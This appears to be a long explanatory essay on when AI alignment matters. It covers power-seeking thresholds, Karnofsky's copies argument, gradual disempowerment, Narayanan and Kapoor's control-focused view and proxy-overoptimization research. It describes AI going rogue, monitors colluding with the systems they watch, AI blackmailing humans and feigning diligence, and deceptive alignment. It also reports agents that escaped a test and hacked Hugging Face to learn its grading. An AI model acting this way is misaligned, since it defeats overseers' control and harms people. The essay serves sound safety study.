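Some conditions concern how the AI acts and what it wants. It has to make plans, follow them consistently and consider plans that involve going rogue. It also has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but may not have time. Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of these conditions, and that developers will keep building agents that do, because customers want assistants that can manage long projects.

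He is much less sure about the remaining condition, that going rogue must look better to the AI than its best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee considering hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million and living on the run. Her choice depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live as a fugitive, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

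One simple way to write this down is that an AI goes rogue if

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

where *p* is its chance of success, *A* is the value it places on the power it would gain, *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do, *F* is how bad it considers failure, and *S* is how satisfied it would be if it behaved. Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 20, *F* is 50 and *S* is 30. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is 15, so the AI behaves. At 95% it is 73.5, so the AI goes rogue. The switch comes at about 62%.

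The AI's goals stay the same throughout this example and only its chance of success changes, which is why a system can behave well for years and become dangerous when someone gives it more power. Its goals still affect how high that chance must be before it goes rogue. If developers trained it to dislike lying and stealing much more, so that *I* was 60, the chance would have to reach about 89%.

Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Better computer security is option control because it lowers the AI's chance of success. Societies use both against crime, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks alignment researchers have focused too much on two extremes: AI that people could trust with unlimited power, and restrictions that would hold however bad the AI's motives were.

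The classic argument is about an AI with a decisive strategic advantage because such an AI is almost certain to succeed if it seeks power, and it has so many routes to power that it can avoid the ones it dislikes. It would therefore seek power as long as it preferred ruling the world to its best alternative. Whether weaker systems would seek power depends on the details of their motives and options.

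Carlsmith sets the threshold at what he calls a global vulnerability condition. Humanity is in this condition when it keeps control of its future only because its restrictions on AI work, because AI systems with a real chance of taking power choose not to, or through a mix of the two. The extreme case would be a single dominant AI. Humanity would also be vulnerable if many AI systems could take over together, or if each could separately stop following instructions, with the combined effect that people lost control.

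Carlsmith thinks people can probably avoid creating a single dominant AI, but mainly by using other powerful AI systems to monitor and restrain the strongest one. People would then depend on the monitors too, and the monitors might cooperate with the system they were supposed to watch. Staying below Yudkowsky's threshold this way could therefore take humanity over Carlsmith's. Carlsmith suggests that part of the answer is to use monitors that aren't agents or that care only about the immediate task, since checking code for hidden flaws doesn't require long-term ambitions.

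### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever has the computers to train one can also run a huge number of copies.

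He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power it would take to build AI capable of transforming the world. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Therefore:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The developer could use the computing power that trained the AI to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times Google's staff, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer, so there could soon be billions of them.

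The number of copies depends on how much more computing power it takes to train an AI than to run it. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the number of people in the US armed forces.

Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AI systems, because they could recruit human allies through payment, blackmail or promises, and have them rent servers elsewhere. The systems might also use a company's own servers for their plans while appearing to work hard for the company. Keeping the number of copies small would not necessarily help, because an escaped AI could copy itself onto any computers it could hack or rent.

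Other people hope for a balance of power, in which different companies and governments have AI systems that hold each other in check. Karnofsky thinks this fails if the systems all have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with each other. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

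The argument assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, and Karnofsky explicitly leaves the reasons for another time. He therefore shows what human-level AI could do with bad goals, not how likely it is to have them. The assumption about coordination is a large one, because 300 million copies could not act as a single force if they disagreed with each other. Copies of one model would probably share the faults of its training, but Carlsmith notes that each copy might want power for itself. Even a very large number of copies would need laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments for some of the science behind new weapons.

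If Karnofsky is right, alignment has to work by the time AI reaches human level, not later, when AI is far beyond it. That may not be much earlier than Yudkowsky's deadline, since he expected AI to pass through human level quickly.

### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) set the threshold at "prepotent" AI, without assuming that the dangerous system is an agent with goals of its own. Deploying prepotent AI would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

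Critch and Krueger deliberately don't require superintelligence in their definition of prepotent AI. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Similarly, an AI could be prepotent because it copied itself and used up resources too quickly for people to intervene. It could also be prepotent because it was better at research and engineering than all the world's experts together, or because it could persuade nations to hand over control of their resources. Critch and Krueger also count any collection of automated decision-makers as an "AI system", whether or not its members cooperate, so a prepotent system could be thousands of products from competing companies.

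"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" uses an unusual definition of misalignment. It calls a prepotent AI misaligned if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species could not survive. One reason for this definition is that people want different things, which makes it difficult to say what it would mean for AI to be aligned with humanity as a whole. But nearly everyone agrees that human survival matters, and it is fairly clear whether humans have survived.

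Human survival is also fragile because people need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, while machines can already work on the seabed and on Mars. A huge, unstoppable change to the Earth could remove any of these conditions as a side effect. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would almost certainly kill anyone who landed on it.

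However, nobody would choose an AI arbitrarily, and Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much care developers take. Under their definition, a prepotent AI that kept humanity alive in comfortable captivity forever would not count as misaligned, although most people would consider that a terrible failure. The definition works as a minimum that everyone can agree on, but it leaves out the loss of control that worries Carlsmith.

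### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Krueger helped to write, argues that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because they need people. Voters and consumers steer these institutions deliberately, but the need for human work and judgement also keeps the institutions serving people. This effect is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed that work and judgement. If AI did most of the work, people could lose their influence without any AI system attacking them or trying to take it.

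People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and because the customers earn money from their own work. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced workers, most people would lose their main source of income and therefore their say in what the economy produces. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster competitors that didn't.

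In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might stay rich through investments or government payments but have little influence over the economy. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until some could no longer afford necessities. The warning could come late, because in the paper's simplified model wages grow at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

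Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other, harmful ideas could survive without human followers. The paper's early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and some models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

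States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Countries that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing might become even less responsive, because it would need neither its citizens' money nor their obedience.

These changes could also make each other worse. Suppose a government taxes the profits from AI and gives every citizen a generous income. This solves the economic problem but makes the political one more serious, because citizens now rely on the state for their income while the state no longer needs them. If a later government cuts the payments, they can't threaten to strike.

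On this view, the threshold depends on how much of society's work machines do rather than on any one machine's abilities. Kulveit and colleagues see the danger in machines becoming more competitive than people in almost all of society's roles, though they don't give a percentage.

### Would people resist, and would alignment help?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this account treats technology as a force that society merely undergoes. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. But people interpret what is happening and act on it. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail, and the expectation of mass unemployment could set off strikes, bans or political upheaval long before the jobs disappear.

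This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that states could use AI to anticipate unrest and stop it. But they explain how resistance might fail without showing that it probably would, so Jedlička is right that the path they describe is less certain than it sounds.

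His alternative isn't very reassuring either. He expects the approach of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, which could change society abruptly. This suggests that early resistance has a better chance of succeeding, because workers have the most leverage while employers still need them.

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system separately would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because people could lose influence even if every system did exactly what its designers intended. For example, a shipping company's AI might faithfully follow the directors' wishes and replace the staff. Competitors might then do the same to survive, and the government might automate its tax office to save money. Hardly anybody would want the overall result, even though every AI had obeyed its owner.

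The answer is less clear if "aligned" means serving humanity as a whole and not just the owner. Such systems might warn people about what was happening and help them agree on limits. But companies might prefer more obedient systems from another supplier. Misaligned systems would make matters worse, so alignment is still necessary, but it has to be combined with measures that directly protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest first measuring that influence, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes.

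In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says gradual disempowerment would remain a major problem even if humanity survived the other threats from AI. He knows of no good solution. His view is a reason to worry about AI at a fairly low level of capability, but a much weaker reason to work on alignment in particular.

### Harm from systems already in use

The version of this view with the lowest threshold holds that AI has already passed it. Companies have deployed systems that pursue poor proxy objectives and affect enormous numbers of people, so work on those objectives is worthwhile however AI develops.

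A common example is a system that recommends videos to maximise watch time. Thorstad mentions watch time as the sort of simple instruction that can badly misrepresent what people care about, and Kulveit and colleagues say recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive. If such a system led a billion people to waste ten minutes a day on videos they later regretted watching, they would lose about 60 billion hours a year in total. The combined harm would be large, even though hardly anyone would suffer much individually and the company could change the system at any time.

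People who set the bar higher can accept all of this. Karnofsky calls misinformation, unemployment and social injustice real concerns, but says that if they were the biggest problems with AI, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries. He considers civilisation robust because it has survived world wars and huge social changes without seeming close to collapse. The main reply to him is Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis that such harms add up to a collapse.

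It is also debatable how much of this harm comes from misalignment. A company that sells advertising may want long viewing times, in which case its system is well aligned with its owner. Regulation or competition would then help more than better training methods. Alignment work is most useful where the company is also unhappy with the result, for instance because viewers tire of the service and leave.

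The argument from present harms therefore supports fairly practical work. Developers could ask viewers a week later whether a video was worth their time and train the recommender on the answers. They could test systems in unusual conditions before release and make it easier for operators to notice and correct a bad objective. The argument gives much less support to research on AI that hides its goals or resists being switched off, because a video recommender does neither.

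The problems of present and future AI overlap. Critch and Krueger said in 2020 that the AI of the time posed no existential risk, but that some solutions to its problems might also work on more powerful systems. They thought the safety problems of self-driving cars, for example, were worth solving partly for this reason. They also thought questions about fairness and accountability could become matters of survival if AI gained enough influence over the world.

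But Critch and Krueger warned that a method that works today but fails on more powerful systems could make people feel safe when they aren't. Asking viewers for their opinion, for instance, works only while people can judge what the system produces. They therefore think that asking which safety methods will keep working as AI improves is an important source of research problems in its own right.

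## The view that limiting AI's power matters more than aligning it

Nobody knows which alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, so some people would rather rely less on an AI system's goals and more on restricting what it can access. The best-known defenders of this approach are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and have since developed it in a newsletter of the same name.

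The title "AI as Normal Technology" misleads many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolution, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They call AI "normal" because they think it will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admit that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they added "Normal" to signal their disagreement with people who treat AI as a complete exception.

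### From capability to power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is how powerful AI will become, not how intelligent. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

They reduce the fear of losing control of AI to a chain with two steps:

more capability → more power → loss of control

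Anyone who expects AI capability to keep rising can try to prevent harm by limiting the power that capable systems gain or by making powerful systems safe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that people can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment to make a powerful system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power, and they have little faith in alignment as the main defence if that fails.

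*AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up from May 2025, argues that people constantly confuse capability with power. Its example is the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei first lists proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels, which are capabilities. He then adds taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if its environment allows it.

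Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful about blocking the first step, partly because people can use AI too. They doubt that AI acting alone will be much more capable than people working with it, even at persuasion or forecasting elections. Chess is an exception, which they attribute to speed. When a real task needs superhuman speed, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and leave people in charge of the rest. In their guide, they add that many limits on an AI's power are external, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

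Carlsmith would call this option control, although he wants developers to shape an AI's motives as well.

### How to limit a system's power

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, discussions of control concentrate on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it is running. The other is having a person approve every action, which removes most of the benefit of automation. That person either approves everything without looking or loses out to a less careful competitor.

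They recommend a range of methods between these extremes, mostly from ordinary engineering. The power-grid controller that ignores spare capacity shows how the methods might work:

- **Auditing:** before connecting the controller, engineers run it on data from past cold evenings and see that it leaves too little in reserve.
- **Monitoring:** an alarm tells the staff when reserves fall unusually low, so that they can step in.
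- **Fail-safes:** if something goes wrong, the grid returns to a simple schedule that engineers know is safe. Stock exchanges have a similar device, the circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too far.
- **Least privilege:** the controller can reach only what it needs for its job, so it can adjust generators but can't switch off the alarm.
- **Reversible actions:** the controller may put a power station on standby, which the staff can quickly undo, but not shut it down completely.

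Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on AI safety research, including the idea of using simple, reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

None of these methods corrects the controller's goal. It would still try to save money by cutting spare capacity, but ten million people would keep their electricity. The third camp's case is most persuasive here, because the engineers don't have to work out everything the controller's goal should include. They do have to know that reserves matter, which the operator forgot. But setting a minimum reserve is easier than deciding what every megawatt of spare capacity is worth, and with several separate safeguards, one may catch a problem the others miss.

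### Why companies would keep AI under control

Safeguards cost money and slow things down, so people need an incentive to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of that incentive, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense. They want regulation to provide the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. The two authors think safety helped cause these outcomes, which seems plausible. But the evidence comes from a handful of companies in an industry where everyone can see a crash and officials can take the cars off the road.

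They cite social media as a case where the market failed. Recommendation algorithms may have done a lot of harm, but particular harms are hard to trace to them, and researchers still disagree about how much they do. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, while regulators were slow to act. So the market argument works much better when people can tell who caused the damage.

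Narayanan later gave another reason for companies to supervise AI in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. If an AI agent succeeds on 70% of a company's tasks, the company can automate those tasks if they are always the same ones, but it has to check everything if the agent might fail at any task. Standard tests don't distinguish between these two kinds of agent. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately in models that three leading developers had released over about two years, and found that it had improved by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy had risen sharply. He concludes that, for now, companies can't safely leave a general-purpose agent to do high-stakes work unsupervised.

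This is a good reason to supervise today's agents, but it will weaken as agents improve. A company will closely supervise an agent that deletes its records every month, but will probably stop supervising one that has worked perfectly for three years. The market therefore discourages frequent mistakes much more than rare ones, while the first two camps worry most about a single failure by a system that had seemed trustworthy.

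### Misalignment as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They criticise the "paperclip maximizer" scenario, in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to get more materials. They ask readers to imagine a robot sent to the shop to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give AI important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so an AI that took instructions this literally would never get access to the world's resources.

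An example from Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay makes this process look less dependable. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why AI spreads slowly where safety matters, but it also shows a bad system passing its tests and reaching patients. The tool only advised doctors, though, which is a point in favour of limiting AI's power.

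Tests are even less reliable if a system behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise, a problem researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by using AI to detect deception, examining the system's internal workings and adding defences outside it.

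Giving an AI increasingly important tasks step by step, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, doesn't solve this problem because, as Carlsmith's work suggests, the AI may behave well at every step until its chance of success is high enough. Looking inside the system could help, but Narayanan and Kapoor say how much depends on the system's design and on how much people invest in such methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their trust in defences that work whatever the AI's goals are. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop fraudulent emails, because a model asked to write a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish a salesman from a criminal. Spam filters and browser warnings still protect people from these emails. Similarly, a well-defended power grid is harder for either a criminal or a misaligned AI to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment with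 making chatbots less offensive and easier to sell, but they point out that it can conflict with limiting AI's power. A model needs more information about the user to judge whether a request is harmful, so its developer may be tempted to give it access to the user's private data.

They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk might be zero, and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. This is a reasonable description of the uncertainty, but it doesn't make the problem less urgent, because astronomers had to keep measuring to find out whether the asteroid would hit.

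### Why no level of capability is a milestone

*AGI is not a milestone* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not be a turning point like the first nuclear weapon, though many people expect it to be. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and it changed the world almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI.

In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no laboratory test could establish whether a system meets this definition, because that depends on what people allow AI to do. An AI could not fully replace a medical researcher unless society let it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not allow, however capable the AI is. Definitions based on test scores are easier to check, but a system can meet them without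 being very useful in practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AGI's effects to come slowly because diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, takes time. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric ones, they gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned their factories around electricity and trained workers differently. Companies will likewise have to build products around AI and reorganise their work, and governments will have to change laws. So the two think safety policy should not change even if a company announces tomorrow that it has built AGI.

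If they are right, nobody can find the impact threshold from test scores alone, because so much depends on the setting. A threshold could still exist, even if it isn't a sharp line. A parent who can easily carry a two-year-old to bed will fail with a fifteen-year-old, though no single day marks the change. Similarly, people could lose control of AI gradually, without anyone being able to say which model made the difference.

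Narayanan and Kapoor do allow for one kind of sudden change. AI might become able to improve itself without limit, and this might cause some abrupt effects even if most of the economy changed slowly. They therefore want early warning systems for self-improvement, and they think this ability could arrive before or after anything people would call AGI.

### Harm that doesn't wait for diffusion

Slow diffusion is much less reassuring when someone wants to use AI to do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson made a related objection in May 2026. He agreed that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but thought its risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

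In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They say their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares, and never depended on slow diffusion. But an AI that set out to do harm wouldn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it either, so slow diffusion doesn't protect against misalignment of that kind.

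They still oppose extraordinary intervention, by which they mean action that responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They doubt that restricting AI models would work for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the basic techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones.

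People who hold this view would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find weaknesses in their computers before attackers do. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. These measures would help whether the threat came from a criminal or a misaligned AI, and would still help if AI turned out less dangerous than people feared.

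Limiting the damage AI can do may well be easier than aligning it perfectly, but it requires many different institutions to act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at organising this, and they describe its record on resilience as underwhelming.

### Competition to hand over control

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to fall behind their competitors if they make a person approve every AI decision. But they argue that regulation has solved this kind of problem before. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once cut corners on safety because other people bore the cost, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves.

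They see no straightforward reason for countries to race in this way either, because an accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. They contrast nuclear weapons, which led to an arms race, with nuclear power, which did not. Accidents with self-driving cars may mostly hurt the country that allowed them, but the claim is less convincing for an AI agent that can break into computers on another continent.

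In a 2026 interview, the political scientist Yascha Mounk suggested to Narayanan that existing companies may struggle to replace human judgement, but someone could start a new company designed around AI. Narayanan replied that this was a key point on which he disagreed with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation.

Narayanan said in his keynote that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He thinks that treating this future as inevitable and hoping alignment will make it safe means giving up before the political fight has started. He also said that winning this fight would be hard and wasn't guaranteed.

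The 2025 essay predicts that market incentives will mostly keep companies from giving AI too much control, while the keynote urges society to stop them from doing so. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) accept that economic incentives partly explain the industry's focus on automating work, but they argue that it could develop AI to assist people instead. Even if people lost the political fight, alignment would still matter, because a company run by a decent AI would be a better employer than one run by an AI that pursued an arbitrary goal regardless of the harm to people.

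### Systems that take power nobody gave them

Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI's power as something people give it through how they design its surroundings. But a capable system might gain more power on its own. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the test was graded. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first announced an attack by unknown AI agents, and that OpenAI confirmed several days later that the agents were its own.

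In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack, and that talk of AI with intentions of its own lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. OpenAI concluded that preventing future incidents will require better security and sustained investment in both alignment and control.

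In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between the security experts and the alignment researchers. They agree that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have stopped the attack. They also argue that alignment alone can't prevent such incidents. But they now stress that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem" and will remain possible only if people invest enough in it as the agents improve. They want research on better methods, practical tools based on existing ones, and changes inside companies so that people use them. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

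This is more cautious than their position in 2025, when they wrote that keeping control would not require technical breakthroughs. The incident supports their belief in external limits, since better ones would have worked. It is harder to reconcile with their belief in market incentives, because a leading AI company had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an embarrassment and still failed to protect against it. The incident also shows why an AI's goals matter even when people rely on external limits. Agents whose goals gave them no reason to get around the test would have put much less strain on its defences.

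### Exceptions and the limits of the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and pressures that need separate study. This is a large exception because armed forces may want AI to act faster than an enemy can respond, which gives them a reason to remove the human checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about any company whose AI is in use almost everywhere. A careless company normally goes out of business, but one with that much reach could do enormous damage first. For example, an agent that controlled nearly every consumer device might destroy a catastrophic amount of data. They propose preventing such concentration, so that one mistake can't happen everywhere at once.

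Finally, they decline to look beyond the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today's but people still control it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. They expect people to be better able to plan for the next stage once this one arrives.

Putting limits on AI's power ahead of alignment is sensible if the next stage comes slowly and alignment research can be done in time. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable, so the limits would have to hold against increasingly strong systems. In his keynote, Narayanan said his framework applies unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, and acknowledged that people might be unable to stay ahead of AI in some distant future. If alignment would be essential at that point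 and might take decades to work out, people would have to start on it while limiting AI's power was still enough to keep them safe.

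## Whether a wrong goal does more harm as capability grows

The case for starting alignment work early depends on a flawed goal doing more harm when a more capable system pursues it. Researchers have tested this with mathematical models and experiments, mostly by giving an agent a proxy objective and letting it optimise increasingly hard. For a given proxy, they have often found a point beyond which further optimisation makes things worse. But that point depends on the proxy, the task and how much the agent has learned about what people want, so there is no single level of capability at which this happens for all AI.

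### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled the world as a list of features that people want more of but that compete for limited resources. The agent optimises a proxy goal that covers only some of these features. They proved that if the optimisation converges, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy does cover.

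In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which people care equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. They can have any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither can fall below zero. The best they can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64.

Suppose an agent starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty and maximises happiness alone. It can use spare resources to raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings the total from 6 to 6.58, nearly the best possible. After that, it can only increase happiness by giving up beauty, and it finishes with 4.25 happiness and no beauty, well below the original total. If the agent starts with 2 units of each, it finishes in the same place, but the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off.

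Neth uses the example to criticise a stronger result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They proved that, under a technical condition, optimising a proxy can push people's true utility below any level, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough. The neglected feature in the example is beauty, which can't fall far enough because it stops at zero. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously do harm in such cases too.

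His first objection matters more in practice, because it means the damage depends on how far the neglected things can fall. A minimum reserve on a power grid raises the lowest level spare capacity can reach, so it limits the harm from a controller that ignores it, however well the controller optimises. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards, as long as the controller can't remove that limit.

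Including everything people value in the proxy may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it weighs them wrongly, it may serve as many terrible meals as it can. In another of the paper's examples, an AI controls two railway switches that together have four possible settings. It values three settings as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. The AI would pass a test that allowed one disagreement in four.

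Cross and colleagues also prove that no such test is strict enough in a world that varies continuously. No matter how rare and slight the disagreements with people that the test allows, some goal will pass it and still lead to the worst possible outcome once the AI optimises hard enough. They construct such a goal by taking people's true values and adding a very narrow spike of extra value at the worst state. They accept that this is not a natural goal for an AI to have, and that they have shown only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

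*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural mistake, in which the proxy slightly rewards a step on the way to the real goal. In its model, an agent that maximises its average reward can stay at that step forever, because going on to the real goal means a long stretch without reward. A charity's AI that was slightly rewarded for having money in the bank might likewise never spend any.

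### Sudden drops and gradual declines

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more harm with the same flawed reward. They built four simulated environments and varied the size of the agents' neural networks, how finely the agents could control their actions, how noisy their observations were and how long they trained. More capable agents often got a higher flawed reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

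In some cases an agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and its true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and warn that they make AI harder to monitor, since a system just below such a level can look safe. These changes were the closest thing to an impact threshold observed at the time, although the agents were small and the harm was simulated.

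In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a smoother pattern in language models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. The researchers used one reward model to stand in for people's true preferences, trained proxy reward models on its judgements and optimised language models' answers for high proxy scores. One method was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

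Their curve for this method is

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *R* is the gain in true reward and *d* is the distance between the optimised model's behaviour and its original behaviour. More precisely, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant *a* reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and *b* how quickly it starts to mislead. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, for example, the gain reaches 2.5 at a distance of 5 and is back to zero at a distance of 10.

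Gao and colleagues found that larger language models reached their peak at about the same distance as smaller ones, with a similar gap between proxy and true scores, so they did not go wrong sooner. This doesn't fit neatly with the finding by Pan and colleagues that greater capability often lowered true reward. The most likely explanation is that "capability" covers both how much a model can do and how hard someone optimises it for a particular score. In the language models, optimising harder for the score caused the damage.

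### What tests in 2025 and 2026 add

The curve depends on how much the proxy has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, each recording which of two answers was better. The best achievable gain was roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. A developer who sets *K* well below log *M* wastes some of the data, while one who sets it well above risks optimising the proxy's mistakes.

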